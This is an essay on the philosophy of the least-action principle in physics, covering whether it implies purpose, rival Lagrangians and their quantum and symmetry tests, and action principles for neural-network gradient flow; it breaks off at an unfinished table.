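The action is stationary in all these cases, whatever the duration or the sign of the multiplier. But a stationary value is much harder to see as a goal than a minimum is. Aristotle required an end to be good, and at a saddle the action is neither as low nor as high as it could be.

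Leibniz's "most determined" path does not have to minimise the action, but saddles are a problem for his criterion too. At a minimum or a maximum, no neighbouring path has the same action as the true path, but at a saddle some do. On the 4-second journey, a deviation of 1.96 metres in one arch combined with 1 metre in two arches leaves the action unchanged, as does any scaled-down version of the same combination. The true path differs from these neighbours only in that its action is stationary.

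Even when the action is not a minimum, the condition that it be stationary can still be a real requirement on the complete motion. Glick, who defends the least-action principle as an explanation in its own right, argues that a system's whole history can be subject to such a requirement without the system moving towards a goal.

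## The modern debate over final causes and the action principle

Few modern writers share Maupertuis's belief that nature minimizes action because a wise creator designed it that way. Modern writers disagree about whether the action principle explains motion at all and, if it does, whether the explanation has to mention a purpose. Gondran and Gondran quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who used the principle constantly but objected to its wording. He complained that a molecule moving freely on a surface, which takes the shortest path, "seems to know the point to which we want to take it", as if it were alive.

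### Planck and the test of relativity

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that the principle of least action "occupies the highest position among physical laws" (quoted in Glick). His main evidence was that relativity had overturned many older theorems but not this principle.

Planck's reason was that all observers agree on the value of the action, however they move relative to one another. In relativity, the action of a free particle of mass m is −mc² times the time that passes on a clock travelling with the particle, and everyone agrees on what that clock reads. In Newtonian mechanics, the action depends on the observer's motion. If a 1 kg ball lies still for a second, its action is 0 for someone standing next to it and 2 joule-seconds for someone who walks past at 2 m/s.

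However, relativity changed the Lagrangian. The general scheme survived, in which some Lagrangian gives the motion, and Planck himself distinguished this scheme from its particular versions. A principle is easier to keep if one may choose a new Lagrangian whenever the laws change. For a system with one coordinate, no new law of motion could refute the scheme, because every such law has a Lagrangian. Planck's argument is stronger for systems with several coordinates, because most conceivable laws for those have no Lagrangian, and the relativistic laws might have had none either.

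According to Terekhovich's *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, Planck thought that final causes were just an alternative, equally valid form of ordinary causality. He did not conclude that nature pursues ends.

### A choice of convenience

The physicist Ernst Mach thought the action principle added nothing to Newton's laws and was useful only because it economized on thought.

Accounts differ on how the logical empiricists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to rid science of metaphysics, treated the principle of least action. *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield 2004) says they strongly rejected variational principles, partly because the older discussions were so full of teleology. *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth* (Stöltzner 2002) finds that they mostly kept silent about the subject, and that teleology was not what worried them.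 Moritz Schlick had been Planck's student, and Hans Hahn and Philipp Frank had close ties to Göttingen, where David Hilbert used the principle to put physical theories on an axiomatic footing. On Stöltzner's account, they mistook Hilbert's method for Planck's metaphysics and avoided both. Stöltzner's version is probably safer, because he studied the question directly and Butterfield mentions it only in passing.

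In a textbook on variational principles, Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam argued that physical laws can generally take either a differential form, like Newton's second law, or an integral form, like the action principle. They held that the choice between them "depends on convenience alone" and that metaphysical conclusions drawn from the integral form are therefore "scientifically unintelligible".

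Not every differential law has a Lagrangian. Douglas's pair of equations, ẍ + ẏ = 0 and ÿ + y = 0, has none. One can still give it an action by adding unobserved variables, but the two forms then no longer describe the same system. So whether a law has an ordinary action principle depends on the law itself and not only on notation.

It is also doubtful that two formulations are equal in every respect just because they make the same predictions. Terekhovich cites Feynman's remark that three versions of the law of gravitation, one of them a minimum principle, are scientifically equivalent but psychologically very different for someone trying to guess a new law. *Causality in Physics* (2026) still describes it as striking that an action replaces forces that push objects around. Yourgrau and Mandelstam could accept all this, since it concerns how physicists think. They have good grounds for denying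 that watching a system move could favour one form over the other.

### Reading the equations as causes

Butterfield offers a reason to reject final causes that does not depend on a general dislike of them. The action principle leads to the Euler–Lagrange equations, which determine the whole path, and so the value of the action, from the initial positions and velocities. We can therefore treat these initial conditions as the cause of the motion and the stationary action as one of its results. Butterfield thinks this reading is "surely just as good" as the one based on final causes.

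But if the two readings are equally good, it is not clear why we should reject either. The equations can be solved backward in time as well as forward. If we know that the ball lands at t = 2 with a velocity of −10 m/s, we can calculate its earlier flight, just as we can calculate its later flight from the launch data. Butterfield's preference for the launch comes from what we already believe about causes.

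Data from one moment determine a motion more reliably than data from two. A weight on a spring that leaves the centre at any speed is back there after half a period. Infinitely many motions therefore place it at the centre at both moments, and none takes it from the centre to a point 1 metre away in that time. Its position and velocity at one moment, however, always determine exactly one motion. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the destination helps to determine the path, but it doesn't affect the claim that the goal is a stationary action, because each of those infinitely many motions has a stationary action.

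### Two kinds of action

Gondran and Gondran also want to replace final causes with initial data, but they do it by changing the action. They argue that textbooks confuse two functions.

The first, which they call the Euler–Lagrange action, is the action of the best path between two given positions in a given time. For the 1 kg ball going from height y₀ to height y in a time t, it is

S₁ = (y − y₀)²/2t − 5(y + y₀)t − 25t³/6.

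For the flight that returns to the ground after 2 seconds, this gives the familiar −33.3. The launch speed on the best path is (y − y₀)/t + 5t, which is 10 m/s for this flight. Calculating it requires knowing where the ball ends up, which is what bothered Poincaré.

The second function, the Hamilton–Jacobi action, starts from an initial action S₀(y) that covers every height at once. The slope of S₀, divided by the mass, is the launch speed of a ball at that height. The action at a later time is the lowest value of S₀(y₀) + S₁ over all starting heights y₀. If balls leave every height at 10 m/s, then S₀ = 10y and

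S₂ = 10y − 10yt − 50t + 50t² − 50t³/3.

The slope of S₂ with respect to y is 10 − 10t, the velocity of the balls at each moment, and it contains no reference to a landing. S₂ also obeys an equation that carries it forward in time,

∂S₂/∂t + ½(∂S₂/∂y)² + 10y = 0.

This is the action that Gondran and Gondran assign to nature, while S₁ serves an observer looking back.

The distinction is real, but it supports less than its proponents hope, because defining S₂ as a lowest value still means fixing a final position and time and comparing the paths that lead there. Only the differential equation goes forward from initial data, so this repeats Butterfield's argument with a different equation.

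It is also unclear what S₂ is for a single ball. A ball on the ground has one launch speed, and both S₀ = 10y and S₀ = 10y + y² give it correctly. The two formulas give different launch speeds only at other heights, where there is no ball. Gondran and Gondran say that S₀ describes how the particles were prepared, which makes more sense for a beam of particles than for one ball.

The function can also break down while the motion continues. Suppose weights on identical springs start from rest at every distance from the centre. With mass and stiffness equal to 1, S₂ at position x and time t is −½x² tan t. After a quarter of a period, all the weights reach the centre together and tan t becomes infinite, but each weight passes smoothly through the centre.

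### Feynman's sum over paths

Quantum theory gives a different kind of explanation for how a ball comes to follow the stationary path. Feynman's path integral gives the probability that a particle starting at A will be at B a certain time later. The calculation has four steps.

1. Consider every path from A to B that takes the given time, including paths that violate Newton's laws.
2. For each path, divide the action S by ħ, the reduced Planck constant, which is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Treat the result as an angle, called the phase, and draw an arrow of fixed length that points in that direction. In symbols, the arrow is the complex number e^{iS/ħ}.
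3. Add all the arrows, head to tail.
4. Square the length of the total. Apart from a constant factor, this is the probability.

Every path has an arrow of the same length, so no path contributes more than another. The differences come from how the arrows of neighbouring paths combine.

For the ball's flights y = a·t(2 − t), the action exceeds its lowest value by 1.33(a − 5)². Near a peak height of 4 metres, changing the height by only 2.5 × 10⁻³⁴ metres turns the arrow through a full circle, so the arrows there point in every direction and cancel. Near the true height of 5 metres, the action is almost flat, and the height has to change by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about a hundredth of the width of a proton, before the arrow points the opposite way. The arrows within that range mostly point the same way and supply nearly all of the total.

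This is the classical limit, in which actions are enormous compared with ħ and only paths very close to a stationary one survive the cancellation. But an electron's mass is so small that, on the same two-second flight, the peak would have to move 1.7 centimetres before the arrow reversed, so a broad band of paths contributes.

The cancellation depends only on whether the action is stationary, so a saddle point works as well as a minimum, which is an advantage over any account that requires the action to be minimized. Glick adds that a careful derivation needs subtler methods than setting ħ to zero, and traces the idea to Paul Dirac in 1933.

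### Whether quantum theory removes purpose

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in *Causation in Science* (2018) that the path-integral explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of the principle. Her argument is appealing because nothing in the path integral has to compare the paths or choose between them.

Glick reconstructs the argument in steps and objects to each one. On this reconstruction, proponents hold that the action principle follows from the path integral as a limiting case, so we should regard it as a consequence of the path integral. They then reason that because the path integral involves no purpose, the action principle involves none either.

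Glick questions the derivation because the letter S may refer to a different quantity in quantum theory than in classical mechanics, and because ħ is not zero. Neither point seems very damaging, since the number computed for each path is the same in both theories, and for the ball the error from ignoring ħ is far smaller than a proton. Glick accepts that physicists widely regard results of this kind as explanatory.

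Glick also argues that agreement between two theories does not show which explains the other, since any successful quantum theory had to reproduce the motions that the action principle already predicted. But the relation is not symmetrical, because the path integral implies the action principle for large objects, while the action principle does not imply that electrons interfere. Glick replies that the action principle is more general in another way, because it applies to every possible law of motion, but Douglas's pair of equations shows that it does not.

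Glick argues more convincingly that a derived principle can still be true of the world. Temperature derives from the motion of molecules, but a thermometer still measures something real. Likewise, if the action principle did describe a purpose, deriving the principle from quantum theory would not by itself rule that purpose out.

The remaining claim is that the path integral is free of purpose. Glick points out that its paths run through configuration space, where each point represents the positions of all the particles at once. For two particles this space has six dimensions, so interference between paths is not literally a collision of waves in ordinary space, although people often compare it to ripples crossing on a pond. Feynman apparently treated the paths as a means of calculation. On that view, Glick says, the path integral gives correct predictions but no causal mechanism that could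 replace purpose.

This seems to ask too much of Ben-Menahem. An explanation can make purpose unnecessary without describing a mechanism. The path integral explains the ball's stationary action by the cancellation of arrows, and it does so for every possible landing place without treating any as a goal. Glick is right that quantum theory does not rule out purpose, so someone can still believe in it. But the principle no longer gives them a reason to, at least if the puzzle was how the ball comes to follow the path of stationary action.

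### Treating possible paths as real

Terekhovich goes further and takes the many paths literally. The action principle compares the actual motion with others that break the laws of physics. The flight that peaks at 4 metres, for example, has 32 joules of energy at launch and 40 at the top. Butterfield notes that nearly all the paths in Hamilton's version of the principle violate conservation of energy like this, and complains that philosophers have neglected the role of such possibilities in mechanics.

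On Terekhovich's view, a system moves along all its possible paths at once, in a "possible realm" of the world, and these motions combine to produce the one we observe. This explanation therefore doesn't require the system to have foreknowledge of its destination. The idea borrows from Leibniz, who thought that possible things strive for existence and that the combination with the most "essence", or perfection, comes to exist. Terekhovich takes the action to be one measure of that essence.

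Essence is hard to define on this account. Terekhovich first proposes that a path with less action has more essence, then notes that the actual path sometimes doesn't have the least action, and concludes that having less action is not exactly the same as having more essence. Without another way to measure essence, we can tell which path has the most only by seeing which one the system took. The comparison with quantum theory does not help, since all paths in Feynman's sum have arrows of equal length. The stationary path dominates because the arrows of neighbouring paths point in nearly the same direction as its own, rather than because it wins a competition with them.

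### Constraint or coincidence

Glick proposes that the action principle explains motion the way a conservation law does, through a requirement that is neither an earlier cause nor a later goal.

The idea comes from the philosopher Marc Lange, who distinguishes requirements on the laws of nature from by-products of those laws. *Laws and meta-laws of nature* (Lange 2007) applies the distinction to symmetries. The fundamental laws may all happen to stay the same over time, or there may be a deeper requirement that any law do so. Lange compares the first case to the fact that no cube of gold is larger than a cubic mile, which doesn't explain why any particular cube is small. A requirement can explain why the laws share a symmetry, because it would still have held if the laws had been different. Lange thinks science has to discover whether there are any such requirements.

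Lange himself says that people have sometimes interpreted the action principle as a constraint, but more often as a coincidence. Glick argues that it is a constraint, on the ground that it is resilient. It held for Newton's laws and still held when relativity replaced them, so we might expect it to hold under other laws too. Glick admits that this notion of resilience is hard to make precise.

The mathematics of Lagrangians allows a partial test. With one coordinate, the principle excludes no law of motion, so it cannot explain why the ball obeys one law rather than another. With more coordinates, the principle is not resilient in general, because it would have failed if the world had obeyed Douglas's pair of equations.

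Glick could reply that a constraint should exclude laws, and that Douglas's pair is not a possible law of nature. This reply is consistent, but it makes resilience a much stronger claim. The pair contains no contradiction and is easy to solve. To show that nature could not have obeyed it, Glick would need more than the fact that physicists have found no fundamental law like it. Friction does not settle this either way, since Lange, like most physicists, sets it aside as not fundamental.

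The record of success is still impressive, and Glick says that anyone who denies a constraint has to accept a puzzling coincidence. However, the path integral offers a third possibility. If the classical laws are all limits of quantum theories that assign each path a phase S/ħ, they would all have stationary actions for that reason, and the principle would be a by-product of quantum theory. This leaves open why quantum theories have actions, but the answer would not be that classical paths must make the action stationary, because in quantum theory that is only approximately true.

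Lange and Glick call such explanations non-causal, but Ben-Menahem calls constraints in physics causal because she counts any general constraint on change as a cause. *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem* (Farr, 2021) discusses how much depends on this choice of word. The choice matters very little for the question of purpose, since neither version mentions a goal.

### The argument over dispositions

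A related dispute concerns what makes the action principle true. Some philosophers hold that the world ultimately consists of objects and their dispositions, such as salt's disposition to dissolve in water. In *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, Katzav (2004) sets final causes aside and argues that the principle is incompatible with this view.

Katzav's first argument starts from the principle's comparison of paths, which assumes that a particle's action could have had other values, even with the same mass, starting point and starting velocity. (Most of the comparison paths have a different starting velocity, but those that share it are enough to derive the equation of motion.) He infers that the particle could have obeyed a different equation of motion. But if the particle's dispositions are essential to it, its properties allow only one such equation.

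Smart and Thébault (2015), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited*, discuss the philosopher Alexander Bird's reply that the other paths may need to be possible only in the weak sense that they can be described without contradiction. Water that is not H₂O is possible in this sense, although nothing that is not H₂O could really be water. The reply seems to work, because we can calculate the action of a flight that peaks at 4 metres without supposing that this ball, launched in the same way, could have followed that path.

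Katzav's second argument is that the principle explains why a system obeys its equations of motion, and therefore why its objects have the dispositions they have, so dispositions cannot be the final explanation. Katzav accepts that the principle can also be derived from the equations, but points out that physicists usually derive the equations from the principle. Smart and Thébault answer that this practice does not show which explains the other. Physicists also do not always follow it. Hilbert derived the equations of general relativity largely from an action, but Einstein had found them first by another route.

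The remaining question is why the dispositions of so many different things lead to a stationary action. Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, proposes that being Lagrangian is an essential property of every physical system. Smart and Thébault find this rather ad hoc, since one can ask why it is essential. Their own answer is not much better. They say that stationary action follows from the dispositions that exist, and that nobody can ask why those dispositions exist and not others. But objects with the dispositions in Douglas's equations would have no Lagrangian, so there is something to explain, even if a believer in dispositions has to leave it unexplained.

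*Dispositions and the Least Action Principle* (2022) treats the principle as part of the framework of classical physics and identifies dispositions with the charges that govern interactions, such as electric charge. This matches how physicists write Lagrangians, in which a charge sets the strength of one term. The paper also seems to concede part of Katzav's point, because on its account the framework is not itself a disposition of anything.

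Smart and Thébault also assume that the properties and forces in a physical system determine a unique Lagrangian. If dispositions determine only how things move, this assumption is false even for a ball in the air, because different Lagrangians can give the same motion.

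## What could single out one Lagrangian as the real one

Non-uniqueness leads to a short argument about purpose in the action principle:

1. If a system moves as it does in order to make some quantity stationary, there is a fact about which quantity that is.
2. Many systems have several Lagrangians that are not trivially equivalent, and every motion of such a system makes all of their actions stationary.
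3. So the system's motions do not determine which of these actions is the goal.

On this argument, the system may still have a goal, but nobody could find out what it is just by watching the system move. The argument also doesn't cover every system, since a planet moving in a plane has only one Lagrangian, apart from trivially equivalent ones.

Changing the circumstances usually makes it easy to tell which of two goals a person has. If someone walks to the bakery every morning, we can find out whether they want the bread or the walk by seeing what they do when the bakery is closed. This test does not work for a ball in the air, because its rival Lagrangians give the same motion for every possible launch. Evidence for one of them has to come from outside the ball's law of motion.

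### Quantum differences between rivals

Quantum theory is the most obvious candidate for singling out one Lagrangian. In Feynman's sum over paths, each path contributes an arrow whose direction depends on its action, so the actions of paths that the ball never takes also matter. Redmount and colleagues point out that two rival Lagrangians generally give different values for the difference in action between the same two paths, and therefore lead to different quantum theories.

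The usual action, for example, is the same for two-second flights that peak at 4 and at 6 metres, so their arrows point the same way. The ball's second Lagrangian, L′, has units of energy squared, so we divide it by the ball's energy of 50 joules. With this rescaled L′, the actions of the two flights differ by 0.43 joule-seconds, so their arrows differ by more than 10³² full turns.

Quantum theory also fixes the scale of the Lagrangian, because doubling the action doubles every arrow's angle. It does not fix the overall sign. Reversing the sign turns every arrow into its mirror image, which leaves the length of the total, and therefore every probability, unchanged. So we can't use quantum theory to determine whether nature prefers a least action or a greatest one.

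A total time derivative usually has no effect either, since it turns all the arrows between two endpoints by the same angle. Redmount and colleagues mention an exception, the Aharonov–Bohm effect. In classical physics, a magnetic field inside a long coil does not affect the motion of an electron that cannot enter the coil. The field adds a term to the Lagrangian that is a total time derivative in any region that does not surround the coil. But the term turns the arrows of paths on one side of the coil by a different angle from those on the other, and this has observable effects.

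The overall sign has no effect, but the relative sign of two parts does. Take the particle on two equal springs. In quantum theory, a single spring with angular frequency ω has the energies ħω(n + ½), where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The usual Lagrangian, L₁, adds the energies of the two directions, while the mixed-sign Lagrangian, L₂, subtracts one from the other:

- L₁ gives ħω(n₁ + n₂ + 1).
- L₂ gives ħω(n₁ − n₂).

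The third Lagrangian, L₃ = ẋẏ − xy, turns into L₂ if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so it gives the same energies as L₂.

The levels are ħω apart in both cases, so we could not tell which Lagrangian is right from the frequency of the light the particle emits. But under L₁ the lowest energy is ħω, and only one state has it. Under L₂ infinitely many states share each level, and there is no lowest energy because n₂ can increase without limit. Such a particle could keep losing energy to its surroundings forever and would never reach thermal equilibrium. Real oscillators settle into a lowest state, which is good evidence against L₂ and L₃.

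A weight on one spring also has rival descriptions that lack a lowest level. In *To what extent do the Classical Equations of Motion Determine the Quantization*, Cisło and Łopuszański replace the energy E with √(2E), which gives the same classical motion. In units where ħω is 1, the usual levels are ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. The new levels are 2n + a for every whole number n, including negative ones. The theory does not fix the value of a, which lies between 0 and 2.

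This example is less convincing than the one with two springs because the new momentum becomes infinite whenever the weight passes the centre. The missing lowest level also depends on Cisło and Łopuszański's choice to write the new energy in a form that is negative on one side of the centre, although √(2E) is never negative.

Hydrogen provides a more realistic test. Henneaux and Shepley's Lagrangians for central forces contain a constant κ, which is zero in the usual Lagrangian. In the simplest quantum version, J − κ replaces the angular momentum J in the energy formula. Hydrogen's second level includes states with and without angular momentum, and basic quantum theory gives both an energy of −3.40 electronvolts. If κ were a tenth of ħ, their energies would be −3.74 and −3.37 electronvolts, respectively. In real hydrogen, the energies differ by less than a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt,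 so κ must be zero or extremely small.

Physicists have discussed such cases since at least 1950. In a paper from that year, cited by Romero and Zamora, Eugene Wigner asked whether the equations of motion determine the commutation relations, which limit how precisely quantities such as position and momentum can be defined at the same time.

Simplicity is not a good substitute for these experiments. Redmount and colleagues consider requiring the energy to be a polynomial in the momentum, but find this ad hoc. They add that the correct energy for a free particle is the relativistic √(p²c² + m²c⁴), not the simpler p²/2m. They had no general principle for choosing between rival Lagrangians.

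The philosopher Sheldon Smith wrote in 2008 that one should not "appeal to quantum mechanics to select the privileged classical Lagrangian" (quoted in Shi 2025, *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*). That is reasonable if we want to know what classical mechanics implies on its own. But people who think that balls and planets have goals are making a claim about real objects, which obey quantum theory.

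Defenders of purpose have another reason to hesitate before relying on the quantum evidence. It comes from the sum over paths, which already explains the ball's stationary action without appealing to a goal.

### Symmetry as a test

Another approach is to require the Lagrangian to share the symmetries of nature. For a free particle this works very well. Newtonian mechanics looks the same to two observers who move past each other at a constant velocity u. If a Lagrangian f(v) respects this symmetry, then f(v + u) and f(v) can differ only by a total time derivative. A function of v alone is a total time derivative only if it has the form a + bv, with constants a and b. Differentiating twice removes these terms and leaves

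f″(v + u) = f″(v).

Since this has to hold for every u, f″ is constant, and f is ½mv² apart from trivial changes.

The relativistic Lagrangian fails this test but passes the corresponding one in special relativity, where times and distances also differ between observers. We can't tell which symmetry to require by watching free particles, so physicists had to learn it from light and from fast particles under known forces.

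*Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* derives an equation that connects the multiplier with a given symmetry, and adds it to the Helmholtz conditions before solving them. For two equal springs, requiring symmetry under rotations leaves only L₁, apart from a constant factor and a total time derivative.

Romero and Zamora also use rotations to rule out rivals, but this does not exclude one of their descriptions of the two springs. Its energy is −ω times the angular momentum, and in its quantum version x and y cannot both have exact values. This description does not come from an ordinary Lagrangian, so it does not contradict the uniqueness result. They reject it because it stops making sense as the springs weaken, when the particle should become free.

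Friction is a harder case. The equation ẍ = −γẋ has at least three symmetries: shifting any motion in space, shifting it in time, or adding a multiple of e^(−γt) to the position gives another possible motion. *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* works out which multipliers go with each symmetry. In the table, G stands for any function that is never zero.

| Symmetry | Multipliers that have it | L = ½e^(γt)v² | L = v ln v − γx |
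|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in space | G(ve^(γt))/v | yes | yes |
| Shift in time | G(v + γx)/v | no | yes |
| Adding a multiple of e^(−γt) | e^(γt)G(v + γx) | yes | no |

No Lagrangian has all three symmetries, because the first two together require the multiplier to be a constant divided by v, and the third excludes that. Requiring only the first two selects the logarithmic Lagrangian, which breaks down for an object at rest. But if we ignore constant factors, as we do when we call two Lagrangians trivially equivalent, the exponential Lagrangian has all three symmetries, because shifting the time only multiplies it by a constant. The equation of motion does not determine whether we should ignore constant factors.

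### Angular momentum without rotations

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the action gives a constant of motion. Suppose that moving each point (x, y) a small distance in the direction (a, b), where a and b may depend on x and y, leaves the Lagrangian unchanged. Then

a ∂L/∂ẋ + b ∂L/∂ẏ

stays constant. A rotation moves points in the direction (−y, x). It leaves L₁ unchanged, and the constant is xẏ − yẋ, the angular momentum.

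Rotations change L₃ = ẋẏ − xy, but a squeeze, which stretches x by some factor and shrinks y by the same factor, leaves it unchanged. A small squeeze moves points in the direction (x, −y). Since ∂L₃/∂ẋ is ẏ and ∂L₃/∂ẏ is ẋ, the conserved quantity is again xẏ − yẋ. The same particle's angular momentum is therefore conserved because of rotational symmetry under one Lagrangian and squeeze symmetry under the other.

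Friction provides another example. According to *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians*, the constant of motion ve^(γt) comes from a shift in space under the exponential Lagrangian but from a distortion of time under the logarithmic one.

Smith used the two springs to argue against Lange, who argues that symmetries, as requirements on the laws of motion, can explain conservation laws. Under different laws of motion, the conservation laws might have failed while the symmetries still held. Shi illustrates this with a world Lange discusses, in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Its laws are the same in all directions and at all times, but energy and angular momentum are not generally conserved. Smith objected that "conservation of angular momentum need not be associated with invariance under rotations", and that we have no good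 reason to prefer L₁ to L₃.

Shi replies that the quantity conserved under L₃ is not angular momentum, because its formula in terms of the momenta is xp_x − yp_y instead of xp_y − yp_x. This reply does not work because p_x is ẏ and p_y is ẋ under L₃, so the formula gives xẏ − yẋ, the ordinary angular momentum.

Shi's other objection is better, and it is a problem for both sides. It rests on the distinction between symmetries of the equations of motion and symmetries of the action, which Brown and Holland (2004) consider crucial in *Dynamical versus variational symmetries*. For example, doubling all distances turns any motion of a spring into another possible motion, so it is a symmetry of the equations, but it multiplies the action by four and yields no constant of motion.

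The equations of the two equal springs are symmetric under rotations whichever Lagrangian we choose. If Lange means this kind of symmetry, Smith has not found a counterexample. But conservation does not follow from symmetric equations alone, as Lange's own example shows. If Lange means a symmetry of the action, conservation does follow, but the symmetry also follows from the conservation law, which makes it hard to see why the symmetry should be more fundamental.

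*Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?* (2020) also finds that Noether's theorem does not show that symmetries explain conservation laws, and gives only practical reasons for starting from symmetries. Brown and Holland, as quoted by Shi, conclude that "the real physics is in the Euler-Lagrange equations of motion". If they are right, there may be no real Lagrangian.

Wigner thought that symmetries and conservation laws are more closely connected in quantum mechanics than in classical mechanics. *Intimate Connections* explains that a transformation in quantum mechanics is a symmetry exactly when it commutes with the energy operator, which leads directly to a conservation law without using an action. But this does not help us choose between L₁ and L₃, because they give different energy operators.

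We have a good reason to care more about rotations than about squeezes, but it comes from other systems. The forces between particles generally depend on the distances between them, which rotations preserve and squeezes do not. Symmetry therefore favours L₁ because L₁ fits with the rest of physics, which we could not have learned from the motion of this one particle.

### Interactions and constraints

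Interactions can distinguish rival Lagrangians more directly. Suppose an extra constant force f acts on the 1 kg ball, and we represent it by adding fy to the Lagrangian. With the usual Lagrangian, the ball's acceleration changes by f, whatever its energy E. If we add the same term to L′/50, the acceleration changes by 50f/E, so a ball with 100 joules would respond half as strongly as one with 50, whereas the response of real balls doesn't depend on their energy.

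A defender of L′ could represent the force differently. The ball still has only one coordinate, so its new law of motion also has many Lagrangians, and some of them resemble L′. The test favours the usual Lagrangian only if we require forces to enter as simple added terms. This requirement is sensible because it lets physicists describe a new situation without starting again, but it concerns our descriptions at least as much as the ball.

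With two coordinates, an interaction can remove rivals altogether. Take the two equal springs again and connect the x and y motions.

| Added potential energy | L₂ | L₃ |
|---|---|---|
| none | works | works |
| ½k(x − y)² | no version works | works after a change: ẋẏ − (1 + k)xy + ½k(x² + y²) |
| ½cx²y² | no version works | no version works |

In the last row, only the usual Lagrangian is left. The condition on the multiplier involves the ratio 2xy/(y² − x²), which changes as the particle moves around the centre, and only the usual Lagrangian's multiplier satisfies the condition throughout. The constant c cancels out of the ratio, so this holds however weak the interaction is.

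This is probably the best reply to the argument from non-uniqueness. Nothing in nature is completely isolated, so a believer in purpose could say that rivals exist only in simplified models and that the real world has just one Lagrangian. That may be true, but it hasn't been shown. If c is tiny, an observer would need very precise measurements, or a very long time, to notice that L₃ is wrong. The single Lagrangian would also describe everything that interacts, so the goal would belong to the ball, the Earth and their surroundings together rather than to the ball alone.

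Constraints can have the opposite effect and add rivals. Prince and colleagues consider a free particle of mass 1 whose velocity has to satisfy ż = −xẏ. (They also print this condition with a plus sign, but the example works only with the minus sign.) Now add a magnetic type of force with the components

(−xẏ − ż, xẋ, ẋ).

The condition makes the first component zero. The other two point in the direction the constraint can push, so the constraint force cancels them. The particle moves as it did before, and someone who sees only the constrained motion cannot tell whether the magnetic force is present. Without the constraint, the magnetic force would curve the particle's path, and the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

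### Whether the selected quantity is a goal

Quantum experiments, symmetries and interactions can all provide evidence that one Lagrangian fits the rest of physics better than another. This evidence does not show that the system moves in order to make that Lagrangian's action stationary.

The argument about light is a historical precedent. The shape of a ray could not decide between Fermat's least time and Maupertuis's least action, but measurements of the speed of light in water favoured Fermat's principle. These measurements gave no new reason to think that light travels as it does in order to save time, although people who already believed that light has a goal could learn from them which goal it was.

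A believer in purpose could instead accept all the Lagrangians, which would give the ball many goals at once. This is consistent, because each flight makes all the actions stationary. But there are infinitely many actions, and since any one is enough to derive the flight, the other goals would explain nothing more.

A more interesting reply is that the ball's goal is to make some action stationary, no matter which. But with one coordinate, every law of motion has a Lagrangian, so the ball would achieve this goal whatever law it obeyed. Similarly, a person who wants to come first in something or other has a goal of sorts, but almost any result would satisfy it, so knowing it would hardly help us predict what the person will do.

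With two or more coordinates, the claim does exclude some laws, such as Douglas's pair of equations, because they have no Lagrangian. But it never excludes an individual path, because whether a law has a Lagrangian depends on all the motions the law allows. Stationarity could therefore be a requirement on laws, like the constraints that Lange and Glick discuss, but a ball could not achieve it by moving one way instead of another.

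## Action principles for neural-network training

Researchers have proposed several action principles for neural-network training since 2025, and the simplest kind takes one line to construct. This may seem surprising, because most laws of motion have no ordinary Lagrangian when several coordinates interact, and a neural network can have billions of interacting parameters.

The usual starting point is gradient flow, the continuous-time idealization of gradient descent:

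θ̇ = −∇ℓ(θ).

Here θ is the list of all parameters, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The learning rate only sets the unit of time. Unlike Newton's law, which fixes an acceleration, this equation fixes a velocity, so the starting parameters alone determine the whole path.

### An action for any learning rule

Suppose that a rule of any kind moves the parameters according to θ̇ = f(θ), and define

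S = ∫ ½|θ̇ − f(θ)|² dt.

The integrand is a square, so S is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the path follows the rule throughout. Every path the rule produces is therefore a path of least action, whatever f is.

The rule does not need to reduce a loss. For example, f could move two parameters around a circle, with θ̇₁ = −θ₂ and θ̇₂ = θ₁. S is zero on every lap, but no loss can decrease throughout a lap because the parameters return to where they started.

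Oja's rule, a model of how a neuron adjusts its connections, is a more realistic case. The neuron's output y is the sum of its inputs x, weighted by its connection strengths w, and the rule is ẇ = yx − y²w. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) points out that the rule does not come from any objective. For two uncorrelated inputs with variances 2 and 1, the average ẇ₁ changes with w₂ at the rate −2w₁w₂, while the average ẇ₂ changes with w₁ at the rate −4w₁w₂. If the average rule were the gradient of some function, these rates would be equal. The paper constructs a function that changes in only one direction as the rule runs, but having such a function is a weaker property than following a gradient.

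The Euler–Lagrange equations of S fix accelerations, so they have more solutions than the original rule. For the circle they are θ̈₁ = θ₁ − 2θ̇₂ and θ̈₂ = θ₂ + 2θ̇₁, which also allow a spiral that moves steadily outwards. S therefore does not give a Lagrangian in the strict sense. Only paths that follow the rule give S its minimum value of zero, but that is because we wrote the rule into S.

### Descent and ascent share a Lagrangian

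For gradient flow f is −∇ℓ, and multiplying out the square gives

½|θ̇ + ∇ℓ|² = ½|θ̇|² + ½|∇ℓ|² + θ̇·∇ℓ.

By the chain rule, the last term is dℓ/dt. This is a total time derivative, so we can drop it as long as the endpoints are fixed. That leaves

L = ½|θ̇|² + ½|∇ℓ|².

Gradient ascent, θ̇ = ∇ℓ, raises the loss as steeply as gradient descent lowers it. Its squared residual, ½|θ̇ − ∇ℓ|², expands to ½|θ̇|² + ½|∇ℓ|² − dℓ/dt. The first two terms are the same as for gradient descent, so dropping the total derivative −dℓ/dt gives the same L.

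Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, trace this action to a 1982 paper by the physicist Edward Witten and give it for any smooth way of measuring distances between parameter settings. They show that the action of a path is at least the difference in loss between its ends, with equality only for descent and ascent.

For a single parameter with ℓ = ½θ², the Lagrangian is L = ½θ̇² + ½θ², and the Euler–Lagrange equation is θ̈ = θ. Both e^(−t) (descent) and e^t (ascent) satisfy this equation. For a path that starts at θ = 1 and lasts two units of time, the required endpoint determines the solution.

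| θ at the end | Path of least action | Change in loss | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
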